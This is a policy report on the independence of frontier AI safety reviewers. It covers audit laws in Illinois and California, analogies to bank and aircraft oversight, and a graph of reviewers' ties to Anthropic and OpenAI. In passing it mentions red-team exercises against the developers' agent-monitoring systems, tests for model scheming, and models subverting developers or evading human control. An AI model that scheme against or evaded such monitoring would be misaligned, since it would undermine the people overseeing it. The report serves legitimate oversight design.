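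For *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim interviewed people at the New York Fed. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. Examiners needed information from the banks' staff and did not want to upset them. One person told him that the deference became visible within three weeks on the job.

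He also blamed the New York Fed's own culture. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and a long search for consensus weakened their warnings. Even an examiner who stayed independent inside the bank could therefore have a finding dropped at head office. Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from outside, so we can't tell from his report how much of the deference came from working in the banks' offices.

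Bank examiners are in a stronger position than METR in some ways. They have a legal right to the bank's records, the bank can't make them leave, and the regulator they work for can order it to change its behaviour. If examiners with those powers became deferential because they wanted cooperation, evaluators who are present only by invitation have a stronger reason to. After six days on site at OpenAI, METR and Redwood said this applied to their own work there.

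METR has one advantage over bank examiners, because it can publish its reports. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so outsiders could not see a warning become weaker between the first draft and the last. When METR publishes, people who have no relationship with Anthropic to protect can criticize the parts that Anthropic has not redacted.

Beim's findings also suggest that the length of an assignment matters. Bank regulators commonly move examiners to another institution after a few years. METR could similarly send different people to Anthropic from time to time, or have a colleague who has never worked there read the evidence before publication. This would mean losing some of the knowledge that makes embedded staff useful.

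### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, which goes further than letting reviewers work inside companies. The FAA does this because the employees know the aircraft and it has too few engineers of its own. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

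*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examined how the aircraft was approved. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

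In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused this silence. The representatives may have thought the issue was under control, or that somebody else would raise it.

The Nimrod and 737 MAX reviews failed in nearly opposite ways. QinetiQ was outside the manufacturer and never read the documents that would have revealed the problem. Boeing's representatives worked inside the company and had the relevant expertise and, in this case, the information, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Being insiders gave them access, but it also meant they worked for a company that wanted the aircraft approved on time.

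METR's staff at Anthropic are better protected than Boeing's representatives, since METR employs them and decides on their careers. The Boeing case more closely resembles that of a developer's internal safety team, or of an employee such as Korbak who works for the developer and deals with its evaluators. It is also relevant to an outside evaluator who hopes to work for the developer later.

Independence at the regulator did not always help either. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. Those experts had reached and reported an independent judgment, so the review failed when managers made the decision.

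After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the representatives individually and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. OpenAI, by contrast, can itself screen Transluce's staff on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access, but that promise does not cover staff whom OpenAI rejects.

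## Laws and standards that say who may review an AI developer

OpenAI could screen Transluce's staff partly because no American law yet specifies who may review an AI developer. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. None of these laws stops a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

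### The clauses side by side

The Illinois law, SB 315, is the only one of the three that makes audits compulsory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's frontier AI law doesn't require them. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a "large frontier developer", whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

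California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. AB 1405 and its companion law, SB 813, both define a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether Anthropic follows its published safety framework might therefore have to register, but a team that criticises a published safety case from outside, as Barrett and colleagues did, probably would not. SB 813 also lets a state agency designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must write its criteria by 1 January 2028.

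The table compares the three laws with the terms that evaluators want for embedded work. Those terms come from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the public letter that more than 200 researchers signed.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The developer | The company under audit, since the state only keeps a register | The company under audit, since the state only designates IVOs | The developer |
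| Who pays | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The company may pay "reasonable compensation" | The company may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | The developer may pay, but not for a particular result |
| Equity and other services | No financial interest beyond the fee | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work | No operational or management dependence on the company | No ownership or control by a frontier AI company; no other significant business with one |
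| Waiting periods | Unclear | 12 months for people who worked on the subject of the audit; none afterwards | None fixed in the law | None among its minimum terms on independence |
| Disclosure | Unclear, though the law requires conflict screening | The auditor tells the company about gaps in access and evidence | The IVO reports relevant changes in its funding and governance every year | Conflicts, methods, access and terms |
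| Publication of findings | Required | The report goes to the company | No duty to publish audits | The evaluator has full editorial control |
| Penalty | Up to $3 million per violation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of designation | None |

The Illinois entries on money come from the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported the penalty, which only the state attorney general can enforce.

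### What the state laws leave open

Suppose an engineer leaves a developer and joins an audit firm that earns 80 per cent of its income from that developer. Thirteen months later the firm assigns her to audit controls that her former colleagues built. The day after she finishes, she accepts a job back at the developer.

AB 1405 probably permits all of this, judging by the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It bars former employees from an audit only if they worked on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It does not treat reasonable payment as a conflict in itself, and it does not limit how much of a firm's income one client may provide. Its ban on auditors discussing a job with the company applies only while they are taking part in the audit. Lawmakers removed a clause in an earlier version that would have extended the ban for 12 months afterwards.

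If the engineer still owned shares in the developer, she would probably fall under the general ban on interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" her independence, but the law sets no threshold for shareholdings. The Illinois rule is clearer because it allows no financial interest apart from the fee. California's agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could close some of these gaps before 2029.

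California will treat licensed accountants as meeting AB 1405's independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards cover shareholdings in much more detail than AB 1405 does, but accountants developed them mainly for checking financial statements. The standards also require competence, and frontier AI safety would be a new subject for most accounting firms.

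According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO is free of "operational" dependence. The term is unclear. A strict reading would disqualify METR's embedded team at Anthropic because of the access that makes its work useful, while a loose reading would disqualify only evaluators whose daily work the developer directs.

The larger uncertainty in Illinois is what the auditor has to judge. The audit covers compliance with the law, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report states whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. A developer could therefore get a clean report by fully following a weak framework, even if its safety case were unsound. Haddon-Cave complained of the same problem at the MOD, where audits looked only at process.

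Illinois also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few exist yet for frontier AI. The companies and evaluators interviewed in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) said evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

None of the three laws appears to limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends considering rotation, because evaluators who return to the same company can become too familiar with it.

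### Voluntary rules

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to set the qualifications high. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

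In the White House Accord, six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. The phrase doesn't specify who chooses the evaluator or which ties are acceptable. OpenAI counts even its consultant-like agreement with Goodfire towards this promise, whereas AB 1405 would bar an auditor from assessing a system it had materially helped to develop.

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard has large gaps. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also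 objects that it requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gave his sister his shares in an AI company and receives a job offer from her during the evaluation. The example is a good test of the rules, but it isn't evidence that any real evaluator has behaved this way.

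His point about donors is more relevant to the reviews done so far. He reads AEF-1 as allowing an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money usually needs funding from someone else, and a donor who owns shares in the developer could create the same conflict of interest. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring IVOs to report changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

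Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Evaluators can't fix this with their own standard because developers control access. A law can do more, as in Illinois, where developers must give the auditor what it reasonably needs. Even there, a developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

### A stricter proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tighter rules than any of these. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the companies they audit. Auditors could earn only a limited portion of their revenue from one client, and registers would record their conflicts of interest. Standard terms of engagement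 would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

A developer can get an unsound safety case passed by shopping around, even if every reviewer is careful and unbiased. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a careful reviewer passes 30 per cent of unsound cases. If the developer can consult five such reviewers before hiring one, and their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one would pass the case is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The chance would be lower if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, but still at least 30 per cent.

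The other rules deal with pressure on the reviewer. An auditor that owns shares in the developer loses money if a bad verdict lowers their price, and one that depends on a single client may not survive losing it. A reviewer who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient, and one who has just left it may be judging friends. A register lets outsiders look for such ties, but the experiment with the jar of coins suggested that readers who know about a conflict may not discount the advice enough.

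A limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client would be hard to apply to so few developers. Under a 20 per cent limit, an auditor would need at least five clients. Buhl and colleagues counted only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist firm would have to audit nearly all of them. It would then be less afraid of losing any one client, but its blind spots would affect the whole industry. A big consultancy could easily meet the limit with unrelated work, so the rule might favour firms that know less about frontier AI.

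Cooling-off periods also reduce the expertise available for reviews. A former employee knows a developer's current systems best in the first months after leaving, when the rule would bar her from reviewing them. Making auditors wait before taking a job with the developer might deter good researchers from becoming auditors. A shorter wait that applies only to the people who decide the verdict would sacrifice less expertise than a wait for the whole team.

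Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such oversight might matter more than the detailed limits, because Gujarat's old rules achieved little without checks on the auditors.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could supply audits or insure audited AI, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But this part of their proposal would restrict their own employers, which makes it easier to trust.

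### Four ways to stop developers choosing their reviewers

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Other authors have proposed several such models, which differ in who would choose the reviewer.

**A pooled fund.** An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support enough independent assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would start the fund and raise its first money.

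One objection to a shared fund is that developers would still control the money collectively. Although they compete, they might all prefer reviewers who don't delay releases. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which doesn't commit them to paying for reviews they don't want. Supporters could reply that a separate body can run the fund once the developers have paid in. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting the verifiers as separate problems. A compulsory levy with an outside board would answer most of the objection, but voluntary contributions would not, because a developer could stop paying after a bad review.

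A government agency could choose the reviewer, at random or by expertise. This would end the shopping around described above. An unsound case would pass a single, randomly assigned careful reviewer 30 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the developer can shop around. California's registry and IVO designations will soon give it a list of auditors, which is much of what it needs for this, but its laws don't let the agency assign anyone from the list.

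Random assignment suited Gujarat because any competent firm could measure smoke. AI reviewers are less interchangeable. An expert on biological weapons, for example, may be useless for judging whether a model is scheming. An agency could reduce this problem by drawing reviewers at random within each specialty. But an agency that understands AI poorly could still choose badly, or choose for political reasons. Political influence is harder to prevent than mismatched expertise, though published criteria and a random draw leave less room for it than a minister's choice does.

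**Licensed private verifiers.** Under this approach, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to judge whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, whereas competing verifiers could update their methods faster.

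The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. It does not appear to have become law. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five verifiers. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

California lawmakers passed SB 813 after removing a provision that would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. Courts would have had to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A court can now consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to look for an easy certificate, and also less reason to hire an IVO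 at all. AI Frontiers mistakenly describes the bill as having failed because it refers to the earlier version.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, giving verifiers a reason to compete by being lenient. Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence, but that threat works only if officials can recognise a lax verifier. For common harms, officials could compare how often each verifier's certified systems fail. Catastrophes would be too rare for that comparison, so officials would have to re-examine a sample of the verifier's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

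**Insurers.** AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay out if it underestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate review, whereas a verifier paid by the developer may only want to keep its client. The insurer would also charge riskier developers more, giving them a financial reason to fix problems even if nobody blocked a release.

This works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected annual cost is $100 million for society but at most $1 million for the insurer. A better review that halved the risk would therefore save society $50 million a year and the insurer at most $500,000. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate such risks. Brundage and colleagues mention requests from insurers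 to settle whether policies can exclude AI risks altogether.

Insurance seems more useful for ordinary AI accidents than for judging the top claim of a catastrophic-risk safety case. A defender of the proposal could reasonably reply that governments can require higher limits or make several insurers share the risk, and that insurers would see smaller failures often enough to learn from them. But a good record on smaller failures is weak evidence about a model that might one day evade human control.

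### Who would be left to do the work

All four remedies need reviewers, and strict rules could exclude many of the best-qualified people. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A permanent ban on former employees would prevent him from reviewing OpenAI, while a 12-month wait like California's would allow him to do so once the wait was over.

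Some people in universities and some safety engineers in other industries have no such ties. Newcomers helped find the gaps in DeepMind's published safety case, but they might struggle to interpret training records or a model's internal reasoning.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia. As a compromise, people without ties could then lead the review and sign the verdict, while former insiders advise them and disclose their interests. The advisers could still steer the result, since the leaders might not know enough to contradict them, but the leaders could at least ask a second adviser from a different company. Training more reviewers without ties would be better, but Illinois developers have to start hiring auditors in 2028, and few people could learn the field from scratch by then.

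## A dependency graph of the bodies that review frontier AI

A dependency graph is a diagram that shows people, organisations, methods and data as nodes (points) and the ties between them as labelled links. It makes indirect ties easier to find. Someone applying California's rules would check whether an auditor owns shares in the developer or recently worked on the subject of the audit, but could easily overlook that two auditors depend on the same donor, or that an auditor's parent company earns money by promoting the developer's products.

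The graph below covers seven bodies that review Anthropic or OpenAI, as of late November 2026. Money is a smaller problem than two other dependencies. OpenAI supplies most of the evidence its reviewers use, and Anthropic would have no outside reviewer with deep access if METR left.

### Conflict graphs in peer review

Conference organisers already use graphs to keep researchers from reviewing papers where they have a conflict of interest. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) describes a graph with lines connecting reviewers to the papers they have a conflict with. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) describes software that looks for the best overall match between papers and reviewers, with three reviewers per paper, at most six papers per reviewer, and no pair with a conflict.

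Such checks usually cover only direct ties. The ALMA radio observatory, for example, has applicants for telescope time review each other's proposals. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), the observatory's software looked for people named on both the reviewer's own proposal and the one under review, and for shared institutions. Reviewers could then declare other conflicts, but the observatory rejected 59 of these claims.

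People can misuse conflict-of-interest declarations. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) warns that a malicious author can declare a long list of conflicts to keep experts away from a paper. One user reported conflicts with 35 institutional domains. An AI developer could similarly claim a conflict to exclude a critic, so every tie in the graph needs a source that others can check.

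Other tools look beyond direct ties between reviewer and author. *ReviewerNet* (2019) shows editors how potential reviewers are connected, and *Architecture of a Conference Management System Providing Advanced Paper Assignment Features* (2011) cites work by Aleman-Meza and colleagues on using social networks to find conflicts. *Safeguarding Scientific Integrity* (2023) maps the authors, editors and reviewers of six articles in a journal's special issue. On two of the articles, the three groups overlapped significantly in their affiliations and past co-authors. That overlap is a good reason to reread the reviews of those articles, but it doesn't show on its own that the reviews were bad.

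### Building the graph

AI reviewers need more kinds of node than conference papers do, because a shared test or dataset can matter as much as a shared employer. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a date and a decision, such as whom to hire for the next review.
2. List the developers, reviewers, funders and lead staff, and the methods, models and datasets that the reviewers use.
3. Record each tie with its kind, date, direction and published source. One entry might read "OpenAI formerly employed Beth Barnes, until 2022, TIME".
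4. Draw the arrow from the node that could have an influence to the node that it could influence.
5. Note whether the tie mainly affects the reviewer's interests or the errors it is likely to make.
6. Ask a second person to look for missing ties, and draw any tie without a good source as a dashed line.

The direction of the arrow depends on the kind of tie.

| Tie | Arrow | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
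| Pays | From payer to payee | Interests |
| Invests in | Both ways | Interests |
| Formerly employed | From employer to former employee | Interests, and errors through shared training |
| Sells to | From customer to seller, who wants to keep the customer | Interests |
| Co-wrote with | Both ways | Errors, and interests through friendship |
| Supplies evidence to | From supplier to recipient | Errors |

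An investment needs two arrows because the investor can influence the company and the company's success affects the value of the investor's shares. If a reviewer's donor owned shares in a developer, a path would run from the developer through the donor to the reviewer.

Ties between reviewers and developers need dates because reviewers change their rules. Barnes wrote in an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, within limits. METR now rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Someone who relied on the old post would record a tie that METR no longer allows, but reading only the current policy could mean missing an earlier donation.

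With the graph drawn, anyone can use it to answer three questions:

- **Do the developer's interests reach the reviewer?** Start at the developer and follow the arrows that affect interests. If they lead to the reviewer, there is a path.
- **Do two reviewers share a source?** For each reviewer, list every node from which the arrows lead to it. Any funder, method or dataset on both lists is a shared source.
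- **Would the loss of one node leave a developer without reviewers?** Delete the node and its links, then see who could still do the review.

### The ties between seven reviewers and two developers

METR is funded by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million through a fund that pools several donors' money. By August 2026, METR had secured about $71 million more in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its named supporters include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which it uses.

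Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. If Apollo takes on investors, they will belong in the graph too.

Some ties come from people's careers. METR's founder, Barnes, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, TIME reported in 2024, and had also worked at DeepMind. METR said in one report that it shared a research centre, Constellation, with some employees of AI developers. It added that some people working on that project had close personal relationships with such employees, according to NPR.

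The reviewers also work with each other and with the developers. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming that the company developed with Apollo, and an early method for reducing it. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, but this tie is weak because the paper has dozens of contributors and states that they do not all endorse every claim.

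Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

SecureBio has a more technical tie, because it created the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. The test is one of the three most common public tests in developers' evaluations of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

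The main links are these:

| From | To | Tie | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Beth Barnes, then METR | Formerly employed METR's founder | Until 2022 | TIME |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | METR | Supply evidence and free model access | 2025 to 2026 | METR |
| UK AI Security Institute | METR | Funds | Current | METR |
| UK AI Security Institute | Apollo | Contracted it to develop tests for deception | Undated | Apollo Research |
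| OpenAI | Apollo | Developed tests with it | 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Supplies evidence | 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI | Transluce and Goodfire | Supplies evidence | November 2026 | ITPro |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Supplies evidence on biological and chemical risks | October 2026 | NDTV |
| OpenAI | SecureBio | Gave access to GPT-6 Astra before release | 2026 | NPR |
| Anthropic | Accenture, then Faculty | Does other business with the parent company | 2026 | NPR |
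| METR | Redwood, and the reverse | Tested OpenAI's monitoring together | October 2026 | METR |
| SecureBio's virology test | Developers' own evaluations | Supplies a method | Undated | Epoch AI |

Dashed lines in the graph mark two possible ties that still need a good source: an investment by Anthropic in Goodfire, and a commercial product sold by Apollo. The funders of Transluce and Goodfire are also missing from the graph.

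### Do the developers' interests reach the reviewers?

A path runs from at least one developer to each of the seven bodies, because each needs a developer's permission to do this work. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free access give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Since all seven have such a path, a board choosing between them has to look at what each path consists of.

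Faculty's path is the most troubling. If Faculty publicly reported that Anthropic's safeguards were poor, consultants at its parent, Accenture, would find it harder to persuade clients to adopt Anthropic's products. A checklist completed by Faculty alone might miss this conflict, because the consulting business belongs to Accenture. Accenture could reduce the problem by giving Faculty's evaluators a separate budget and promising that the sales side will have no say over their careers. When NPR asked about the two relationships, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the conflict.

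METR's path to OpenAI through Barnes looks less serious. She left OpenAI more than four years ago and told TIME that she had been one of its most openly critical employees. If her past affects her judgment at all, it could make her harsher towards OpenAI as easily as more lenient. A rule that considers only the past 12 months would ignore her old job, which seems reasonable in this case.

Apollo has a direct tie that a checklist about money and shares would miss. OpenAI has asked it to assess several claims, including that strong tests do not lead the models to subvert their developers. If OpenAI's evidence includes the tests Apollo helped develop, Apollo will be judging its own work. It might still find faults, and it probably understands those tests better than anyone else outside OpenAI, but another reviewer should check that part of the evidence.

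If the unconfirmed link to Goodfire (dashed) is real, Anthropic owns part of a company that helps monitor training runs at its main competitor. Asking about Goodfire's ties to OpenAI would not reveal Anthropic's stake. Anthropic might benefit from bad news about OpenAI, but as a shareholder it would also benefit if OpenAI remained a satisfied partner of Goodfire, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

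### Do reviewers share money, methods or data?

METR and Apollo have both received money from the UK's AI Security Institute. A checklist of their ties to OpenAI would omit this shared funder because the institute is not a developer. The funding would matter if it led both to concentrate on risks that interest the institute and neglect others. The connection is weak, however, because METR has many other donors and Apollo may have finished its contract before the institute began to fund METR.

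Their shared dependence on OpenAI's records is much more important. All four embedded assessors at OpenAI will use material that the company chooses or approves, and so did METR and Redwood when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose four reviewers look for the same warning sign in a developer's records, each misses it 30 per cent of the time, and their misses are independent. All four would miss it only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the records leave the sign out:

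chance that all four miss it = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

The chance rises to nearly 11 per cent, and adding more reviewers who work from the same records could never bring it below 10 per cent. A monitor that failed to record an event would have the same effect as a developer hiding it. The example overstates how much OpenAI's assessors overlap, since they are studying different questions, but it shows why one reviewer should collect some evidence of its own.

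A reviewer that uses the same methods at several developers can also miss the same weaknesses at each. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood did a similar exercise at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses both times, which is good evidence that the exercises were worthwhile. But if METR's staff tend not to think of a certain kind of attack, both companies may remain open to it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to internal models at Google and Meta as well.

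The virology test creates a similar problem within a single review. If the chapter of Anthropic's risk report that SecureBio is reviewing relies on SecureBio's own test, SecureBio can readily check whether Anthropic ran it properly but would find it harder to notice what the test leaves out. The test is very difficult. According to its creators, virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. But a reviewer with a different method might ask whether a model that scores well on such questions can help someone in a real laboratory.

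### Which reviewers could a developer not replace?

The table shows who would be left among the seven if one node disappeared.

| Node removed | Anthropic's remaining reviewers | OpenAI's remaining reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | SecureBio, on one chapter; Faculty, once it settles its terms | Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio, possibly Redwood |
| SecureBio | METR and Faculty, but no specialist in biology | METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and Redwood, but no specialist in biology |
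| Apollo | No change | METR, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Redwood |
| UK AI Security Institute | Probably no change | Probably no change |

Anthropic and OpenAI would each still have an outside reviewer if any one body were removed from the graph. But without METR, Anthropic would lose its only outside reviewer with both near-employee access and the right to publish without approval. OpenAI spreads its reviews more widely, but each of its assessors has a narrower task.

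METR could stop reviewing for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. For example, a serious leak of one developer's secrets might lead several developers to withdraw access at once. More money would not quickly produce a replacement. Barnes told Business Insider, according to Business Standard, that METR was short of researchers, not funds. It had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The six people it now has at Anthropic would be about a sixth of that staff.

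SecureBio matters for a similar reason. It is the only biology specialist in the graph, and it works with both developers. It also has little bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release, but it got four. Under the AEF-1 standard, at least 20 are often necessary. Losing SecureBio would matter less if government testers or other groups outside the graph could do the same work.

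A competitor could fill some gaps in review in an emergency. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025. Each company had its own tests and little reason to flatter the other, but neither is likely to give a rival the kind of access that METR has.

The developer is the hardest node to replace. If OpenAI withdrew permission, all of its reviewers would lose their evidence at once, however they were funded. A law that guarantees access can solve this problem where donors can't, and the Illinois law is meant to guarantee access for auditors.

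### How the reviewers manage their ties

Most of the published rules deal with money or confidentiality. The table compares each rule with the tie that remains.

| Body | What it says it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses pay from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees; promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove | Free model access, dependence on permission, personal relationships |
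| Apollo | Refuses fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments from organisations it evaluates; removes staff with a financial interest from an evaluation | Fees from clients, joint research with OpenAI |
| Transluce | Takes no pay from OpenAI and will report refused requests for access | Computing and workspace from OpenAI; funders not in the graph |
| SecureBio | Publishes the terms of its tests under the AEF-1 standard | Use of its own test by developers |
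| Faculty | Accenture gave NPR no rule for handling its conflict; Anthropic says the partnership is not exclusive | The parent company's business with Anthropic |
| Redwood | Took no pay for the Hugging Face investigation | Close cooperation with METR |
| Goodfire | Plans to publish what it finds | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo and METR disagree about payment. Apollo thinks evaluators should earn fees, as they do in established industries, at least until something better exists. METR considers independent funding part of what keeps its research accurate. METR's approach gives developers less financial influence, but it depends on donors giving every year, and METR still receives something valuable from the companies. Apollo's approach is easier to expand but leaves it dependent on its clients. Apollo bans fees that depend on the result, but a client who dislikes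 a report can still choose not to hire it again.

METR also restricts what its staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply even to its funding and its relationships with developers. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, and those colleagues can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation makes it less likely that Anthropic's secrets will reach OpenAI through METR. It doesn't address assumptions that the whole staff share, and it may make it harder for METR to notice that both companies have made the same mistake.

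### How far to trust the graph

METR has more links than Goodfire partly because it publishes more about itself. It names its donors, lists its reviews and has disclosed personal relationships that few organisations would mention. Ranking reviewers by their number of known ties would therefore make METR look worse than a reviewer that published nothing. A missing link means only that nobody has recorded a tie. Even METR's long list of donors does not show which of them own shares in AI developers, so the graph would omit any link through such a donor until somebody checked.

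Numbers can make the graph look more precise than it is. Suppose a researcher gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights along a path. She might give Barnes's old job at OpenAI a weight of 0.3 and her influence over METR 0.9, for a product of 0.27, and give METR's free access to OpenAI's models 0.25. The old job then looks like the bigger concern. If a colleague gives the job only 0.2 because it ended in 2022, the product falls to 0.18 and the order reverses. There are no data to settle which weight is right, so it is better to publish the links without weights and let readers judge their importance.

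Long paths also mean very little in a field this small. The head of one nonprofit told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do evaluations. If there were 36 and each had ties to four others, any one of them could reach four in one step, 12 more in two, and the remaining 19 in three. Ties often overlap, which lowers the count, but a path of three or more links should rarely disqualify anyone unless each link is strong.

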